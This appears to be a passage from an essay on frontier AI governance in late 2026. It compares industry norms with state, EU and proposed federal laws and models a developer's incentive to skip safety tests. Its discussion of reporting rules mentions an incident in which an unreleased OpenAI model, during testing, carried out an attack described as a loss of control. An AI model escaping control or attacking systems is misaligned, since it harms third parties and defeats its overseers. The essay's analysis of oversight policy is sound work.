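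But some questions take much less expertise to answer than others. An inspector can check whether a company ran the tests it says it ran without knowing how dangerous the model is. A government can start with questions like this while it hires people who can answer the harder ones.

Companies may use their expertise to shape the rules. Anthropic's leaked draft bill is a recent example. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably have made it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry". Their criticism led Anthropic to promise changes, but only because somebody had leaked the text.

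Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the companies' safety concerns are sincere. But he told Tom's Hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper competitors (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). A coalition of advocacy groups organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants Congress to let the government set binding standards rather than leave that to the companies. This would reduce the conflict of interest, although companies would still lobby whoever set the standards.

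American law also has limited reach abroad, and many of the cheaper open-weight models come from China. A Mozilla report cited by Tom's Hardware estimated in September that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If a law delayed every American release by two or three months, the American lead would shrink to about one or two months, assuming nothing else changed.

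Amodei responds by proposing to combine domestic rules with tighter controls on the export of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Countries can also regulate foreign companies that want to sell to their residents, as the European Union does. Neither measure can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But Chinese developers probably care even less about American researchers' disapproval than about American law, so these limits on regulation are a weak reason to prefer norms.

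Finally, laws written for earlier dangers can miss new ones. Under the California and New York laws, an event generally has to cause actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, to count as a critical safety incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In California, losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it as a loss of control, even though it was one of the most alarming AI incidents so far. Wiblin says that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the attack, so the company may still have broken other laws.

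Even a bill written in response to the attack might not have covered it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after certain incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve a system offered to third parties. The attack began during a test and used an unreleased model.

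Legislators can reduce this problem by setting broad duties and letting a regulator update the details. That makes the rules more flexible, but their strength then depends on who runs the regulator. Officials appointed by a president who encourages self-policing could write very weak rules.

### What binds developers now

The table gives the position in early December 2026. The dates for the American states come from Jonathan Tam's overview *United States*.

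| Place | Main duties for the largest developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
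| Illinois | Pay for a yearly independent audit of compliance | Audits begin in 2028 |

The European rules are the most demanding of these. They require a developer to evaluate its model, while California mostly requires it to explain what it has done. They also carry larger penalties. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

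Tam also mentions a narrower Connecticut law on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks. The promises in the White House accord are not legally binding, and Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety.

### What the federal bills would add

Three serious bills are now before Congress or circulating as drafts. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

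| Bill | Who would test the models? | What is distinctive about it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and possible limits on the speed of AI progress | Discussion draft, with sponsors from both parties |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
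| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Audits and reporting, but no binding federal safety standards | Introduced in July, then revised by Representative Lori Trahan |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would require companies to test models before using them internally as well as before releasing them, so it would cover models like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. The regulator could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which might amount to a ban on fully automating it.

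The bill's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. Its sponsors also promise civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act would mostly turn existing good practice into law. As introduced, it required model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a new official who would license the auditors and have 180 days to write several sets of rules. Unlike California's law, the bill as introduced counted loss of control as a reportable incident even if no one was injured. Its definition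 of catastrophic risk was close to California's, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage (Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

A weak federal law could leave people worse protected than no federal law if it cancelled stronger state laws, which was a real possibility for most of 2026. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws. None of the three current bills would displace stronger state laws, though AP reports that Congress still hasn't settled whether federal law should do so.

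### How norms and laws affect each other

Many of these legal duties began as voluntary company practices. System cards are the clearest case, and embedded evaluators may be next. On 13 September, the day after Anthropic offered to accept independent monitors inside the company, Schiff called such monitors one of the most promising suggestions. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he argued that the law should require them of every AI company. He announced the MONITOR Act less than three months later, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. A voluntary example gives legislators some evidence that a practice is workable and makes it harder for other companies to call it impossible.

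Speaking out can also lead directly to a bill. A proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct a federal centre to track how well AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Rep. Whitesides's office says the bill responds to "Pacing the Frontier", the insiders' statement from July. Its requests were so modest that the statement could hardly restrain a company by itself, but it evidently prompted some legislators to act.

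California's SB 53 can turn a company's own promises into enforceable duties, because the state can seek a penalty if a large frontier developer doesn't follow its published safety framework. But the developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. A company that expected a promise to pause to become inconvenient could legally drop it first. Critics could then quote the company's explanation, and the prospect of that criticism might persuade a company to keep the promise in its framework.

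Disclosure laws also give critics specific claims to check. When Marks complained about Grok 4, he could only say that there was no system card. If a company publishes a transparency report claiming that its model refuses to help with biological weapons, a rival's researcher can test the claim, and an employee can compare it with what she saw. A false statement may also break the law, in which case the researcher can take her evidence to the authorities.

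The threat of a law can strengthen voluntary schemes. The companies signed the White House accord about two weeks after reports that Senate negotiators wanted a regulator with the power to block their models. They may have had other reasons to sign, but they probably preferred promising to hire an auditor to facing such a regulator.

A weak scheme can also help companies avoid a law. Officials who think the accord has dealt with the problem may see less need to legislate, and a president who dislikes regulation can cite it when he vetoes a bill. The accord hasn't had this effect yet. The strongest bills so far appeared within ten weeks of the signing, and Jacobs introduced her outline by saying that "no industry gets to police itself". The accord might do more to prevent a law once a bill reaches the president.

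### One careless release

Suppose a developer wants to release a model four weeks early, so it skips testing whether the model can help with biological weapons. In its published report, the developer says only that it "assessed catastrophic risks".

If only norms apply, a rival's researcher may discover that a company's model gives dangerous advice and post about it. The company replies that it tested the model. Nobody outside the company can check this, just as nobody outside xAI could check what it had tested before it released Grok 4. Some customers leave, and the company may publish a better report a few weeks later, but the model stays on sale throughout.

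If there are laws but no norms, a regulator can still demand a company's test records and discover that they don't exist. But the regulator has to know which company to investigate, and the investigation may take months. If customers, recruits and colleagues don't care what it finds, the company treats the fine as a cost of doing business and looks for the cheapest test that satisfies the rule.

When an industry has both regulation and a norm of speaking out, a researcher's post about missing safety tests gives the regulator a reason to investigate, and an employee who knows about the missing tests has somewhere to report them. The regulator's public finding then settles the dispute, so the company can't persuade customers that its critic was just a jealous competitor.

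To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose the early release is worth $40 million to the company, a public scandal would cost it $30 million, and the regulator can fine it $60 million. Suppose also that critics alone have a 30% chance of exposing the missing tests, the regulator alone has a 60% chance, and together they have an 80% chance.

| What applies? | Chance of exposure | Cost if exposed | Expected cost | Does skipping the tests pay? |
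|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms alone | 30% | $30 million | $9 million | Yes |
| Law alone | 60% | $60 million | $36 million | Yes |
| Both | 80% | $90 million | $72 million | No |
| Both, with a fine of $1 million | 80% | $31 million | $24.8 million | Yes |

Norms and law have a greater effect together than the sum of their separate effects, because each makes the other's penalty more likely. But the last row shows that if the fine is only a token one, the company is still better off skipping the tests, even with active critics. A $100 million fine would be enough without any critics, since 60% of it is $60 million.

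None of these penalties would stop the company from releasing the model if it misjudged the odds or thought it would never get caught. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, the company would need approval first, and the regulator could refuse until it saw the results. That could matter most for an open-weight model, because a fine or a scandal can't get back the copies people have already made.
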